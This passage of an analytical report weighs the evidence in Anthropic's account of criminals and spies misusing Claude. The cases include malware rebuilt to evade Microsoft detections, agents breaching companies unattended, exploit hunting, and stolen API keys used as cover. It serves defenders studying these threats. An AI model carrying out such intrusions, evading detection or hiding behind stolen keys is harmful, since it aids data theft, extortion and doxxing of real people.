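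Sign-in phishing alone would be weak evidence because, as Microsoft acknowledges, other groups use it too. The combination is stronger, but the July account doesn't detail the comparison, so outsiders largely have to trust Microsoft's judgement. The Hacker News wrote at the time that no separate public technical report had corroborated Microsoft's attribution of the campaign to Storm-2945. In August, the Storm-2945 entry in Malpedia, a malware catalogue, still listed Microsoft's post as its only reference.

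In *DNS Poisoning Tactics Expand to Hospitality Wi-Fi*, published eight days before Microsoft's findings, Capraro, Vaughn and colleagues at the security company ReliaQuest likened the hotel campaign's methods to those of APT28, a hacking group linked not to the SVR but to Russian military intelligence, the GRU. They stopped short of attributing the campaign to APT28 because they had found no shared infrastructure or code.

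ReliaQuest's evidence fits Microsoft's conclusion fairly well. Capraro and colleagues listed several differences from APT28's earlier campaign, including new infrastructure, less selective redirection of traffic and the use of sign-in phishing. Microsoft also associates sign-in phishing with Midnight Blizzard. Microsoft's attribution is probably better supported, because it had seen malware and months of earlier phishing that ReliaQuest's report doesn't describe. Both comparisons point to Russian intelligence, so the main uncertainty is which agency was responsible.

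The two companies' evidence also differs from Anthropic's on who the victims were. Capraro and colleagues found compromised networks in several US cities, India and Saudi Arabia, and saw traffic to them from companies in finance, law, health care, energy and retail. Few of the travellers using these networks probably had much to do with Ukraine or drones. But a hijacked hotel network can redirect any guest, and Anthropic says the group used information about guests to decide whom to pursue. The evidence probably differs because ReliaQuest saw the many travellers caught up in the campaign and Anthropic saw only those the group wanted.

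### How independent the accounts are

Microsoft thanks Anthropic and OpenAI for their help with the investigation but doesn't say what either contributed. Anthropic cites public reporting for its own attribution, and that reporting probably includes Microsoft's. The agreement between Microsoft and Anthropic is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they had worked separately.

This matters most for the claims about AI. Microsoft wouldn't normally be able to see what the group typed into Claude, so its statement about "a significant portion" of the operations may depend on what the AI companies told it. The thanks to OpenAI could mean the group also used OpenAI's models, or that OpenAI searched for the group and found nothing.

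The evidence for the hotel campaign is more independent. Microsoft could observe sign-ins to its own cloud service and activity on devices that run its security software. ReliaQuest documented the redirected traffic and some of the same web domains before Microsoft or Anthropic published anything about them. ReliaQuest's report does not mention the attackers using AI.

### Signs that the malware kept changing

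Microsoft saw the group "rapidly iterating" on its main implant, but didn't report in its July account how many versions there were or how far apart they came. Microsoft describes adjustable features for avoiding detection, deceiving users and collecting data. The developers could have been improving any of these, so the changes weren't necessarily responses to detection. The published indicators include only one hash for the implant, first seen on 3 July, so outsiders can't use them to count versions.

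Microsoft found more revealing evidence in a script that stole passwords and access tokens. Comments in the code (notes that explain what each part does) referred to specific Microsoft detections and gave reasons for particular ways of avoiding them, so whoever or whatever wrote the script clearly had Microsoft's products in mind.

The script also got around one of Microsoft's behavioural detections, so the group was doing more than changing file hashes. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether the group was concerned about behavioural rules, but the script suggests that it was. This one bypass doesn't mean that behavioural detection failed in general. Microsoft lists product alerts for suspicious activity at many points in the attack, from the first download to the collection of data, though it doesn't say how often they stopped the group.

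Microsoft thought the author "might have" used AI to write the script because of its consistent coding style and descriptive comments. That caution is reasonable, since AI models often comment their code heavily but so do careful programmers. Even if AI did write the script, the author may have designed it to avoid known detections before anyone had caught it, which would be ordinary tool preparation rather than rebuilding malware after a detection.

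Microsoft also found that the group's control console let operators create new builds of the implant from a menu of settings and send them to computers already infected. The group could therefore replace malware on a victim's machine without breaking in again, which supports the redeployment part of Anthropic's account. But the console could also explain new hashes, because an operator could make a new build for each campaign without help from AI, even if no security product had detected the last one.

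### Five builds in 25 days

Over 25 days, ReversingLabs received five builds of the group's stager, a small program that prepares a system for the main malware. Each build had a different hash. ReversingLabs used fuzzy hashing, which measures how similar files are rather than whether they are identical, and found that the five builds fell into two code variants.

If the builds were evenly spaced, a new one arrived about every six days, and a defender who relied on hashes would have needed a new hash each time. But at least three of the five builds must have belonged to the same variant, so some of the changes were probably superficial. Two signatures, each matching the code common to one variant, might have been enough to detect all five builds.

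This pace doesn't require AI. The Russian group COLDRIVER was using new malware within five days of Google exposing it in 2025, and a small stager should be easier to rebuild than a full implant. ReversingLabs says its data "cannot show whether AI produced it". It still argues that AI has changed the speed of rebuilding, because a person working by hand rebuilds an implant "a few times", whereas a model can do it whenever a scanner flags the file. Either a person or a model could have produced five builds in 25 days.

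The count of five builds is a rough guide to how often the group replaced its malware. The group may have made other builds that never reached ReversingLabs. But the five may not have replaced one another, since an attacker can use several builds at once against different victims.

ReversingLabs says it identified and classified the malware weeks before Anthropic published its report. The company sells malware detection and threat intelligence, and it presents the case as proof of the value of behavioural intelligence and long records of past files. It therefore has a commercial reason to stress that hashes go out of date and that it caught the malware early. Its build count is more reliable than its argument, because counting files takes little interpretation, and its admission about AI does not help its sales. Its link between the files and GTG-20006 appears to depend on Anthropic's report,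 so it is less independent.

### Looking for the rebuild cycle from outside

Even if the cycle worked as Anthropic describes, other companies such as Microsoft and ReversingLabs would have trouble seeing it, because versions that failed the agents' checks might never have reached a victim. Five released builds could have come from five attempts or five hundred. The lack of outside confirmation is therefore only weak evidence against Anthropic's account.

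Timing data could show whether the group was responding to detections. Security companies can record when they receive a file and when their products first flag it. If new builds repeatedly appeared within hours of a detection, and rarely at other times, the group was almost certainly reacting to it. ReversingLabs' five builds have only four gaps between them, which is too few to establish a pattern. Even a clear pattern wouldn't show whether an agent or a person did the work. That evidence would have to come from Anthropic's records or the group's computers.

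Some evidence suggests the malware was eventually detected. ReversingLabs had classified it before Anthropic's report, and Microsoft had seen the main implant by early July and published a hash for it by the end of the month. Both companies may have recognised the malware only after the attackers had used it, so these dates don't show how long victims were exposed.

It's also unclear whether the campaign outlasted the group's access to Claude. Laurente-Ticong (2026), in *Midnight Blizzard Hotel Wi-Fi Attack Targets Travelers*, described the hotel attacks in the present tense on 7 October, two days after Microsoft updated its post, but a news article's tense is poor evidence that they continued. A dated series of builds from before and after Anthropic blocked the accounts would be much better evidence. If new builds became much rarer after the block, Claude had probably been doing much of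 the rebuilding, but if they continued at the same pace, the group either hadn't needed Claude for this work or had quickly found a substitute.

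## Data theft and extortion by suspected ShinyHunters affiliates

GTG-50014 is Anthropic's label for several clusters of criminals who steal companies' data and demand money not to publish it. They relied on stolen credentials much more than on malware, so they had little need for a rebuild cycle like GTG-20006's. AI mainly helped them understand unfamiliar systems and collect data from them quickly. As in the Russian case, Anthropic doesn't name the victims, so the breaches are hard to confirm.

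### Who the affiliates are

Anthropic suspects these criminals are affiliates of ShinyHunters, which Reuters counts among the most prolific cybercrime groups. The FBI has linked ShinyHunters to more than 140 breaches and at least $70 million in extortion payments (Ticong, 2026, *FBI Links ShinyHunters Arrest to 140 Breaches*). That averages roughly half a million dollars per breach, and more per paying victim if some refused to pay.

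Anthropic infers from the clusters' similar approaches and objectives that they belonged to one operation. That similarity is fairly weak evidence, since many gangs steal data and threaten to leak it. *Gotta Breach 'Em All! The Journey Of ShinyHunters*, written by the security company Sekoia with Beazley Security in October 2026, describes ShinyHunters as a brand shared by several distinct clusters. Sekoia thinks this is why the name has survived years of arrests. A shared brand fits Anthropic's picture of loose affiliates, but it also means that the name is little evidence of who works with whom.

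Anthropic gives the most detail about a French-speaking operator with the alias "frkoo". The operator broke into companies and ran a shop for stolen payment cards at a web address that imitated the French national police. The shop's software also made stolen French data searchable, including about 400,000 telecoms records with bank details. Anthropic's August 2025 report had already included a case study of another AI-assisted card shop (Anthropic, 2025). Frkoo left some of the operation's own servers and login details exposed.

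### From exposed credentials to extortion

Anthropic divides the affiliates' work into eight stages. For most stages, it describes what the criminals did without separating AI's contribution from that of people or ordinary software.

Most intrusions began with compromised credentials, though the affiliates also scanned for exposed systems and tricked employees by phone and email. frkoo's system downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and access keys that developers had left inside. A second system gathered stolen access tokens for GitHub, a site where companies store code. The two systems supplied the credentials for most of the confirmed breaches that Anthropic associates with frkoo.

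The 1.8 million figure is weak evidence of AI's role, because ordinary software can search files for secrets, and frkoo used an existing scanning tool on ten rented cloud servers. AI may have helped build or maintain the system, but Anthropic doesn't say so. Martin writes that the affiliates used AI to scan for credentials, which is more specific than Anthropic's account of the app search.

Leaked credentials may have expired or may open nothing valuable, so the affiliates next used automated checks to find the working ones, and they graded some for resale. They then used a working credential to get others inside the same company. AI's contribution is clearest at this stage. In the breach of one software vendor, Claude helped the attacker understand the vendor's developer and sign-in systems, obtain more powerful access, and build tools that copied data from many customers at once.

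The affiliates copied the data out through six kinds of channels, including consumer cloud storage and messaging services, and stored it for reuse and sale. Like GTG-20006, they also set up more ways into victims' systems, in their case by creating new credentials.

Finally, they made money by selling data and access, stealing funds directly and extorting victims. When the victim was a software provider, they threatened to leak its customers' data as well as its own. One attacker also claimed to have collected "bug bounties", the rewards companies pay outsiders for reporting security flaws, from two companies they had broken into and extorted. The rewards were $2,000 and $5,000. Some affiliates also saved money by using AI keys stolen from victims to run their attacks.

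### The incidents and their speed

Anthropic's most striking figures come from different incidents.

| Victim | Reported outcome | Reported speed |
|---|---|---|
| A software provider | Attackers took data belonging to about 200 customer organisations, and more than 2,100 sets of sign-in tokens from over 40 corporate tenants | About 34 hours for the tokens |
| Another software vendor | Attackers took data from thousands of customer organisations | Not reported |
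| A company with a cloud environment | A single stolen developer token led to full administrative control | About three hours |
| An enterprise software company | Attackers stole data in bulk | Hours from first access |
| A technology provider | Attackers took over a terabyte, including millions of payment card records, and put it on a public website to force payment | Not reported |
| An airline | Attackers reached systems holding tens of millions of passenger records | Not reported |
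| An energy company | Attackers claimed they could control car chargers in customers' homes | Not reported |

A tenant is one organisation's separate area within a cloud service. Some rows may describe the same victim, because Anthropic doesn't say whether the enterprise software company is one of the two software firms listed above it.

Anthropic says that "AI agents performed nearly all of the work" in the first incident, but it's not clear how much of the incident this covers. The sentence follows descriptions of both the theft of the tokens and the theft of data belonging to the 200 customers. Shao (2026), in *Anthropic report says AI agents could make more companies worth hacking*, applies it to the data theft, while CyberScoop applies it to the token theft. Anthropic also doesn't explain how the attackers first got into the provider, or whether AI helped them do so.

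The attackers copied a store of sign-in sessions, so the number of tokens they took depended largely on how many sessions were in it. The average of about one set a minute can therefore give a false impression of how fast an agent was breaking into accounts. The tokens were still valuable, but Anthropic doesn't say how many the attackers used.

The three-hour takeover is better evidence of speed, because the attacker had to get from one stolen token to control of the whole environment. But the time depended on what the token already allowed, and Anthropic gives no comparable figure for the same criminals working without AI. A skilled person starting with a powerful token might also have needed only a few hours. Regardless of how much AI contributed, three hours is short enough for a company to lose control of its cloud systems overnight, before its security staff arrive.

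### Vibe hacking

Anthropic calls the affiliates' way of using AI "vibe hacking". The operator gives the AI a general goal, such as finding out what a stolen credential gives access to, and leaves it to work out the steps. The AI examines the victim's systems, writes and runs scripts, summarises what it finds and keeps going until it finishes the task. Shao says that when one approach failed, the attackers told Claude to keep trying others. The term resembles "vibe coding", in which someone describes a program to an AI and accepts the code without studying it.

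Criminals have long automated attacks, but a fixed script works only if its author knows roughly what it will encounter. Companies arrange their databases, permissions and internal tools differently, so an intruder used to have to learn each arrangement or bring in someone who already knew that kind of system. Anthropic says vibe hackers very often don't understand the systems they are stealing from and leave the details to the AI.

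Anthropic infers that "security through obscurity", meaning reliance on attackers not knowing about a system or how it works, is "no longer viable". This is reasonable as advice, because a company can't count on an unusual set-up to delay an attacker for long. But limited permissions can still restrict an agent that understands the whole network. If a stolen credential can read only one minor database, the agent needs a flaw or another credential to get further.

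Vibe hacking also has a drawback for the attacker, because an operator who doesn't understand the victim's systems can't easily tell whether the AI's summary is correct or whether it has missed the most valuable data. This probably matters less to an extortionist than to a spy. A spy who misses the one important message has failed, but half of a customer database may be enough to frighten a company into paying.

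### Speed without new malware

The affiliates were opportunists who could attack any company their stolen credentials gave them access to, whereas GTG-20006, the Russian group, chose people and organisations for their intelligence value and tried to keep its access to them. The affiliates also had less reason to stay hidden for long, since they had to reveal the theft to extort the victim.

Attackers who sign in with stolen credentials leave much less for malware detection to catch. The affiliates' methods partly overlap with those of GTG-20006, the Russian group, which stole cloud email in a similar way, and Anthropic lists backdoors among the ways the affiliates kept access. But Anthropic doesn't describe the affiliates rebuilding malware after it was detected. AI can therefore shorten an attack considerably even when the attacker never has to get a new build past a security product.

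Shao's article suggests that lower labour costs may also make targets of companies that were once not worth a skilled hacker's time. As a hypothetical example, suppose one victim in 20 pays $40,000, so an average intrusion earns $2,000. If each intrusion takes a skilled person 40 hours, the work pays $50 an hour before expenses, and the hacker will probably look for richer victims. If an agent does most of the work and a person supervises for two hours, the rate rises to $1,000 an hour.

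The real gain is probably smaller, because negotiating with victims and selling data also take time, and Anthropic doesn't say that AI did either for the affiliates. Small companies may also have less money to pay a ransom. But Sekoia's history of ShinyHunters supports the idea that these criminals choose targets by the effort required. Sekoia found that the group's targets changed from year to year according to which way in was easiest to use on a large scale, including GitHub tokens, cloud accounts without multi-factor authentication, and trusted connections between business applications. Its list also shows that ShinyHunters was using stolen credentials to steal from many companies at once well before the attacks in Anthropic's report.

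### Whether anyone has confirmed the breaches

Anthropic says it worked with authorities, industry partners and victims to deal with the threat, so at least some victims presumably know what happened. It refers to frkoo's "confirmed breaches" but doesn't say who confirmed them.

Sekoia found that ShinyHunters' publicised figures have repeatedly been higher than what victims later confirmed. Anthropic's figures may be more reliable than the group's own, since the company could observe some of the attackers' work in Claude. Anthropic also labels the control of car chargers and the bug bounties as the attackers' own claims, which suggests that it had better evidence for the rest. But the providers are in the best position to say whether the attackers reached 200 customers, or thousands.

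Microsoft's *Defending SaaS based applications against ShinyHunters OAuth abuse* (2026), published two months before Anthropic's report, describes the same general pattern in campaigns from mid-2025 to mid-2026 that used methods commonly associated with ShinyHunters. The attackers deceived people by phone, compromised suppliers and abused trusted connections between applications to steal data. This makes Anthropic's account more plausible, but it doesn't confirm any particular breach Anthropic describes.

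The theft from thousands of customer organisations closely resembles the May 2026 breach of Canvas, an online learning platform made by Instructure, which has a very large number of schools and universities as customers. Instructure confirmed that the intruder had exploited a problem with its free accounts for teachers (Education Week, 2026). Aviatrix, a cloud security company, attributes the breach to ShinyHunters and describes the same class of website flaw that Anthropic reports, followed by the same step of gaining more powerful access. The two could well be the same incident, but this class of flaw is among the most common on the web, and nothing in Anthropic's account confirms or rules this out.

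Similar methods aren't enough to attribute a breach to GTG-50014. FINRA's *Cybersecurity Alert*, from the body that oversees US brokerage firms, describes an attack on the software company Klue, which Klue detected on 12 June 2026. The attacker used a compromised credential to steal tokens that connected Klue to its customers' other services, then began extorting the affected organisations. The attack broadly resembles the one in Anthropic's report on the software provider with about 200 affected customers. But Klue's attacker used the name "Icarus", and nothing in FINRA's description connects the attack to GTG-50014. Several groups may have found that tokens stolen from one supplier give access to many companies' data.

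A Dutch court ordered 90 days' detention for a suspected ShinyHunters member in September, according to ABC News' *Dutch police arrest a suspected ShinyHunters member; court orders 90-day detention* (2026). *Net Closes Around ShinyHunters with Another FBI Arrest* (Muncaster, 2026) reported on 12 October that the FBI had since arrested a Canadian cybersecurity executive in its own investigation of the group. If either suspect belonged to one of Anthropic's clusters, seized computers could eventually give police better evidence of which companies the attackers stole data from and how much of the work they left to AI.

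## Exploit research, attacks on AI companies and a lone hacktivist

Anthropic's report describes three shorter cases in which attackers used AI for different purposes. GTG-10007, a Chinese-speaking group, used it largely to search for new software flaws. GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal actor, used it to attack AI companies, and GTG-50029, a French-speaking hacktivist, used it to break into political organisations and expose their supporters. The last two carried out their attacks using AI access stolen from other customers, which saved them money and made them harder to identify.

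### Students looking for flaws in security products

The ShinyHunters affiliates mostly got in with stolen credentials, which stop working when the victim changes them. A flaw that a product's maker doesn't know about can be more useful, because it may work against every organisation that runs the product. GTG-10007 put sustained effort into finding such flaws.

Anthropic thinks the group's operators probably live in Changsha, in China's Hunan province, and identifies two of them as computing undergraduates at a university in the province. One had been an intern at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* attributes the whole operation to these two students, but Anthropic says only that they were among the operators, and it's not clear which parts they did.

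The group ran several lines of work in parallel, some of which continued while the operators were away.

| What the group used AI for | Stage | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning foreign government and diplomatic networks, and more than a dozen Chinese companies | Reconnaissance | A growing list of targets |
| Searching for flaws in a major security product | Preparation of tools | Several previously unknown flaws, which the group confirmed in its own lab |
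| Searching for flaws in network appliances, such as firewalls | Preparation of tools | More than a dozen "possible" zero-days in one month |
| Trying exploits on appliances belonging to government organisations | Initial access | Not reported |
| Working inside victims' networks | Lateral movement, and collection and exfiltration | Stolen passwords and data, and access to further machines |

In all, the group targeted about fifty organisations. It took hundreds of megabytes of students' personal data from an education technology company, and it showed that it had enough access to a retailer's systems to change them while they were in use.

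Another line of work doesn't fit the kill chain well. Thirteen AI agents downloaded public material, such as US military contract notices, on a schedule, and other software then summarised it in the style of intelligence reports. Anthropic says the material matched "state intelligence priorities" but doesn't name the state. The Hacker News' *Claude Used to Automate Exploitation and Data Theft Across Multiple Victims* (2026) says the priorities were Beijing's, which is the natural reading.

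Anthropic calls the case espionage but doesn't say that the group worked for the Chinese government. The group collected military material and scanned foreign ministries, which suggests that it did, but it also attacked Chinese companies, which a group spying for China would have less reason to do. The job interview suggests another possible motive, because working exploits would impress an employer in that field and could also be sold. The group may have had a government customer, but the published evidence doesn't establish that.

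### Why this is preparation

An attacker can look for flaws in a copy of a product without touching a victim's systems, so exploit research counts as preparing tools, as writing malware does. It becomes initial access only when the attacker uses an exploit against a victim, as GTG-10007 tried to do with the government appliances.

Defenders can't see this preparation, since a company's security software records nothing when a student in another country studies a copy of it. Anthropic could see the work because the group used Claude for it, but the product's customers could not have noticed anything until an attack began.

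The group's main research target was a product for detecting intrusions. A serious flaw in such a product might let an attacker switch it off or hide from it during the later stages of an intrusion, so Hutchins and colleagues' point that a zero-day alone gains an intruder little is weaker here. Such an attacker might not need to keep rebuilding malware the way GTG-20006 did. Anthropic doesn't say how serious the flaws were, so this is only a possibility.

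The figure of more than a dozen zero-days in a month is also uncertain. It comes from a single workflow, and Anthropic calls the findings "possible". An AI model can misread code, rediscover a flaw that the maker has already fixed, or find a mistake that no attacker could exploit. If, say, only one in four of a dozen findings were real, the workflow would still have produced three usable flaws in the month, which is a lot for a small group that includes undergraduates.

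There is better evidence that the group found some real flaws. The group confirmed several in the security product, and Anthropic says the same research produced working exploits for several families of appliances. But the confirmation came from the attackers' own tests. Anthropic doesn't name the products or say whether their makers have fixed the flaws, perhaps because naming an unfixed product would help other attackers. Without those details, outside researchers can't check the findings, and customers can't tell whether they were exposed.

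Anthropic also doesn't connect any of the reported thefts to a newly discovered flaw. It says some of the group's access came from weak or stolen passwords and from management systems left open to the internet. This fits its broader view that faster work across the whole kill chain is a larger risk than AI-written exploits. The research could matter more later if someone else obtained the exploits.

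### Victims in China and records from abroad

Anthropic says the group concentrated its hands-on work "exclusively" on victims in China. It also says the group took citizens' names, phone numbers and home addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia. The two statements are hard to reconcile, and The Next Web repeats only the second.

The most likely explanation is that Anthropic uses "hands-on" narrowly. In the same sentence, it contrasts the hands-on work with AI workflows that targeted organisations around the world. An automated workflow may have retrieved the agency's records without an operator working inside the agency's network. Anthropic's wording slightly supports this, since it says the group "compromised" the education company but "targeted" the agency and retrieved records from it.

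If that is right, the foreign theft was more automated than the Chinese ones, and an AI system may have taken personal data from a government with little human involvement. Anthropic would probably have drawn attention to such an important finding if it had clear evidence. More simply, "exclusively" is possibly too strong, and the group did most, but not all, of its hands-on work in China. Either way, the case is poor evidence that the group broke deep into foreign government networks. It scanned many of them and tried to exploit some, but the only reported theft from one is that of the agency's records.

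### From hotel bookings to AI companies

GTG-50020 started with more conventional victims, breaking into hotel booking and financial technology platforms for money. It took about 26 gigabytes of data from one victim and sought $1.5 million to $2.5 million for it, through extortion or a sale on criminal forums. Anthropic doesn't report that anyone paid.

The actor then manipulated an AI vendor's automated testing system to obtain the credentials stored there, including the vendor's API keys for several AI providers. These keys are secret strings that let a program use a provider's paid AI models. The actor used them to continue attacking the vendor and other targets, then went after about thirty AI companies in about four days with similar methods.

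The actor attacked seven or eight companies a day. It had found one approach that worked and repeated it with small changes for each target, which helps explain the pace. An ordinary script could have handled the repetition, so AI probably helped most with the small changes, which would otherwise have taken a person some time at each company. Anthropic reports how many companies were attacked but not how many were breached, so the success rate is unknown.

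AI's role is clearest in reconnaissance and initial access. In one setup, a person chose the target and agents did the searching and testing. In another, agents attacked live systems without supervision and collected any credentials they found. The actor also used automation to create verified accounts at exchanges and online marketplaces, which it kept for later use. Creating these accounts counts as preparation, but more for fraud than for breaking into networks. Anthropic says much less about what AI did after the actor got into a company.

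The actor said it wanted access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. It tried more than a dozen routes, and all failed. AI vendors were sensible targets because companies that test models or build products on them may have access that the public doesn't. Anthropic doesn't explain why the actor wanted the model. The actor could have sold the access or used a more capable model for its own attacks.

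The claim that the actor failed comes from Anthropic, the company the actor was trying to get past. Anthropic is best placed to know whether anyone reached an unreleased model, but it also has an obvious interest in being able to say that nobody did. No outside organisation has confirmed its account, and Anthropic can count only the attempts it noticed.

Anthropic calls the case the clearest demonstration so far that criminals are deliberately targeting the AI supply chain, meaning the companies and services that give customers access to AI. The claim is reasonable, since the actor attacked thirty such companies and stated its aim. The case doesn't show how many other criminals share that aim.

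### The hacktivist

According to Anthropic, GTG-50029 is a lone French-speaking hacktivist who attacked European political parties, media organisations, think tanks and their software suppliers in the spring of 2026. The hacktivist got into at least 14 of 42 targets.

Anthropic doesn't name the political movement involved, and Martin notes that the company doesn't describe the hacktivist's motives. Euronews' *L'IA d'Anthropic utilisée pour pirater plusieurs organisations d’extrême droite françaises* (2026) identified the victims as French far-right organisations. Loupia's *Un hacker français a utilisé Claude pour pirater des dizaines d’organisations* (2026) reported that they included one unidentified political party.

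Of the three cases, the hacktivist's has the fullest account of AI's work across the kill chain. Agents did reconnaissance before and after the hacktivist got into a system. In a single session, Claude helped develop and debug an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in website software. The exploit worked against at least four victims. Agents also collected about 140,000 records from a campaign management platform, including people's political opinions.

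Although the flaw was new, breaking into websites through unfixed software is an old method, so the case is consistent with Anthropic's statement that no operation in the report depended on an entirely novel technique. Defenders already have ways to limit the damage, such as watching for unexpected administrator accounts.

The hacktivist also worked to keep access. At one victim, this included tampering with the backups so that restoring them would have brought the infection back. An organisation in that position has to check its backups before restoring them. The hacktivist used a media outlet's website to profile thousands of visitors' browsers, looking for editorial staff whose accounts might be worth taking over.

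Anthropic estimates that the hacktivist took between 12 and 26 gigabytes, including party donor and member records, a mailbox of 15,000 messages, payment data and student applications, some of them from minors. GTG-20006 stole hundreds of gigabytes, and GTG-50020 took about as much as the upper estimate from a single victim. Size is a poor measure of harm, however, because the 140,000 political records may be the most sensitive part of the theft, and if each took up one kilobyte, they would fill 140 megabytes, about 1% of the lower estimate.

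The hacktivist's use of the data was unusual. With AI's help, the hacktivist built a search service that combined the stolen records with tens of millions of other rows, partly from earlier breaches, and published it on the dark web. Visitors could look up people connected with the movement by name, a form of doxxing (publishing private information about people). This belongs to the last stage, the use of the proceeds, and AI's contribution to that stage is clearer here than in the extortion cases.

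### Whether one person did it, and how much was Claude

Anthropic stresses that a single person created the entire search service. Paquette (2026) is less certain, attributing the attacks to one hacker "or one team" in *Comment un hacker a constitué un gigantesque fichier de sympathisants d’extrême droite*, an article published by the French news site L'Informé almost three weeks after Anthropic's report. The people affected included members of a far-right party, regulars on a discussion forum and subscribers to the magazine *Frontières*.

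Paquette also reports that the attacker used at least one other AI model, a Chinese one, to extract and sort the data. This fits Anthropic's statement that some of the hacktivist's agents checked findings from different AI models. Claude's share of the work is therefore uncertain, and blocking the hacktivist's access to Claude would not necessarily have ended the campaign.

Anthropic presents the case as an example of AI turning "low-level" hacktivists into serious threats, but it doesn't say what this person could do before using AI, which makes the claim harder to judge. The hacktivist built specialised tools and exploited an undocumented flaw, and to do this AI could have made a novice much more capable or helped an experienced programmer work faster. The case is good evidence that one person, or a very small team, can now run a campaign against dozens of organisations, but weaker evidence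 that a beginner can.

### Why attackers steal AI keys

GTG-50029 ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys. GTG-50020 switched automatically to a victim's keys once it had them, as did some ShinyHunters affiliates. Anthropic says a stolen key gives an attacker "loot" (something to sell), "compute" (free use of an AI model) and "cover" (a way to hide behind the key's owner).

Stolen keys sell because many people want cheap or unrestricted access to AI. Brokers pass them to unauthorised resellers, who use each key until it stops working and then replace it. The customers include other attackers, people in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its services, and people working for AI companies that want Claude's answers as training data. A thief can therefore make money from a key without carrying out another attack.

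This trade also includes ordinary users' Claude accounts. Nine days before Anthropic's report, *« Merci, Anthropic, vraiment »* (Baba Aissa, 2026) described a customer who learned by email that criminals were exploiting his paid access. Anthropic had detected a wave of hijacked sessions and logged the account out. Some resellers also defraud their buyers. GTG-50021, a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group, offered cheap access to Claude but secretly connected buyers to a different model. Its software also stole the buyers' Anthropic credentials, which the group sold to other resellers.

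The value of free computing depends on the attacker. Suppose, for illustration, that agents use $100 worth of AI on each target. Attacking thirty companies would cost $3,000, which is trivial to a criminal hoping for more than $1.5 million from one victim. Attacking 42 political organisations would cost $4,200, which a hacktivist with no income from the campaign would have to find elsewhere. Stolen keys therefore probably made more difference to GTG-50029 than to GTG-50020.

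The cover that stolen keys provide may matter more to both of them. An AI provider can ban the account behind an attack, but if the key was stolen, the account belongs to an innocent customer. GTG-50029 spread its requests across several keys so that they mixed with the owners' normal traffic. If the provider blocks one key, the attacker can move to the next, while the customer whose key was blocked may lose service.

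Stolen keys therefore reduce one of the risks of using a commercial model for attacks, but they don't remove it. The provider may still be able to recognise an attack from the requests, whoever's key is used, and Anthropic eventually found all three groups. Heavy use can also expose the attacker, because the key's owner may notice an unexpected bill. The three benefits therefore conflict to some extent. A key that runs agents around the clock doesn't provide good cover for long, and a key that a thief has sold to several resellers may stop working before the thief has finished with it.

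Anthropic says that GTG-50020 and the ShinyHunters affiliates stole the keys from its customers and never broke into its own systems. GTG-50029 searched for keys accidentally left in publicly available software. Customers also expose keys in mobile apps, websites and shared code, often unknowingly. Anthropic again has an interest in this account, but it is plausible, because a company that builds a product on an AI model has to store a key somewhere and can easily expose it by mistake.

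Customers often hold keys for more than one AI provider, as the vendor that GTG-50020 attacked did. An attacker with those keys who lost access to Claude could continue with another company's model. Anthropic would then see the activity stop even though the attack was continuing.

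## Which stages AI covered and what people still decided

In all five main cyber cases, AI did reconnaissance and collected data. Anthropic says much less about whether AI helped the attackers keep their access or profit from what they stole. People still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them, although software did part of each job.

### AI's role at each stage

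The table marks the most independent use of AI that the case accounts describe at each stage. "Advised" means AI helped a person do something, such as write software. "Directed" means AI carried out tasks a person set. "Unattended" means AI kept working without a person steering each step, even if somebody had chosen the target beforehand. Where an account is unclear, the table uses the less independent reading.

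| Stage | GTG-20006 (Russian espionage) | GTG-50014 (ShinyHunters affiliates) | GTG-10007 (exploit research) | GTG-50020 (attacks on AI companies) | GTG-50029 (hacktivist) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Directed | Directed | Unattended | Directed | Directed |
| Preparation of tools | Unattended | Directed | Unattended | Not reported | Directed |
| Initial access | Unattended | Directed | Unattended | Unattended | Not reported |
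| Persistence | Unattended | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Lateral movement | Directed | Directed | Directed | Not reported | Not reported |
| Collection and exfiltration | Unattended | Unattended | Directed | Unattended, for credentials | Directed |
| Use of the proceeds | Not reported | Advised | Not reported | Not reported | Advised |

AI had a reported role in 24 of the 35 cells and worked unattended in ten of those 24. Some of these entries are judgement calls. For example, GTG-20006's phishing counts as unattended because automated workflows sent the emails and checked for successful compromises, even though a person chose the targets.

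Anthropic's overview of the cases suggests more autonomy than the table does. It says that agents working for GTG-50014, GTG-50020 and GTG-50029 did reconnaissance, exploitation and theft with minimal supervision. If all three groups used agents this way for all three tasks, six more cells in the table would be marked unattended. The accounts of the individual cases don't describe that much autonomy. For example, Claude helped develop the hacktivist's website exploit, but it's not clear whether an agent or the hacktivist then used it on the victims.

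The entries for the ShinyHunters affiliates come from several clusters of criminals and several victims, so a nearly full column doesn't mean that AI ran one attack from start to finish.

The biggest gap is in persistence, where only GTG-20006 is reported to have used AI. The other groups also tried to keep their access, the affiliates by creating new credentials in victims' systems and the hacktivist by tampering with a victim's backups, but Anthropic doesn't say whether AI did either. The use of the proceeds has a similar gap, possibly because Anthropic sees only what passes through Claude. It can see someone building a shop for stolen payment cards, as one affiliate did with a stolen API key, but not a ransom negotiation in a messaging app.

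Anthropic describes automatic rebuilding of detected malware in only one case, GTG-20006. GTG-10007 also used AI to develop and test malware, but Anthropic doesn't describe it rebuilding the malware after each detection. Two Iranian groups in the report's surveillance chapter, GTG-30004 and GTG-30006, changed malware to make it harder to analyse or detect, but Anthropic doesn't report an automatic cycle for them either. Only one case therefore supports the finding about rebuilding, compared with five for the finding that attackers use AI at many stages.

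### From conversation to scheduled jobs

Anthropic describes a range of AI autonomy that starts with conversation. GTG-30006, for instance, used Claude to build and test malware and phishing pages but not to run live operations. GTG-20006's intrusions fall in the middle because a person made each targeting decision. At the far end, groups of agents worked on several victims in parallel for hours or days. Some scheduled jobs ran with no person involved, including GTG-10007's collection of public documents and GTG-20006's renewal of stolen access tokens.

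GTG-20006 appears at more than one point in this range, so the range describes tasks better than groups. It also combines how long AI works without a person with how much it has to decide. Renewing a token on a schedule takes almost no judgement, and ordinary software has long done such jobs. An agent exploring an unfamiliar network has to decide much more, even with a person watching.

### The decisions people kept

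Anthropic qualifies its account of growing autonomy by saying that people "retained the decisions that matter most to them", including which targets to attack, how to interpret the results and how to profit from them.

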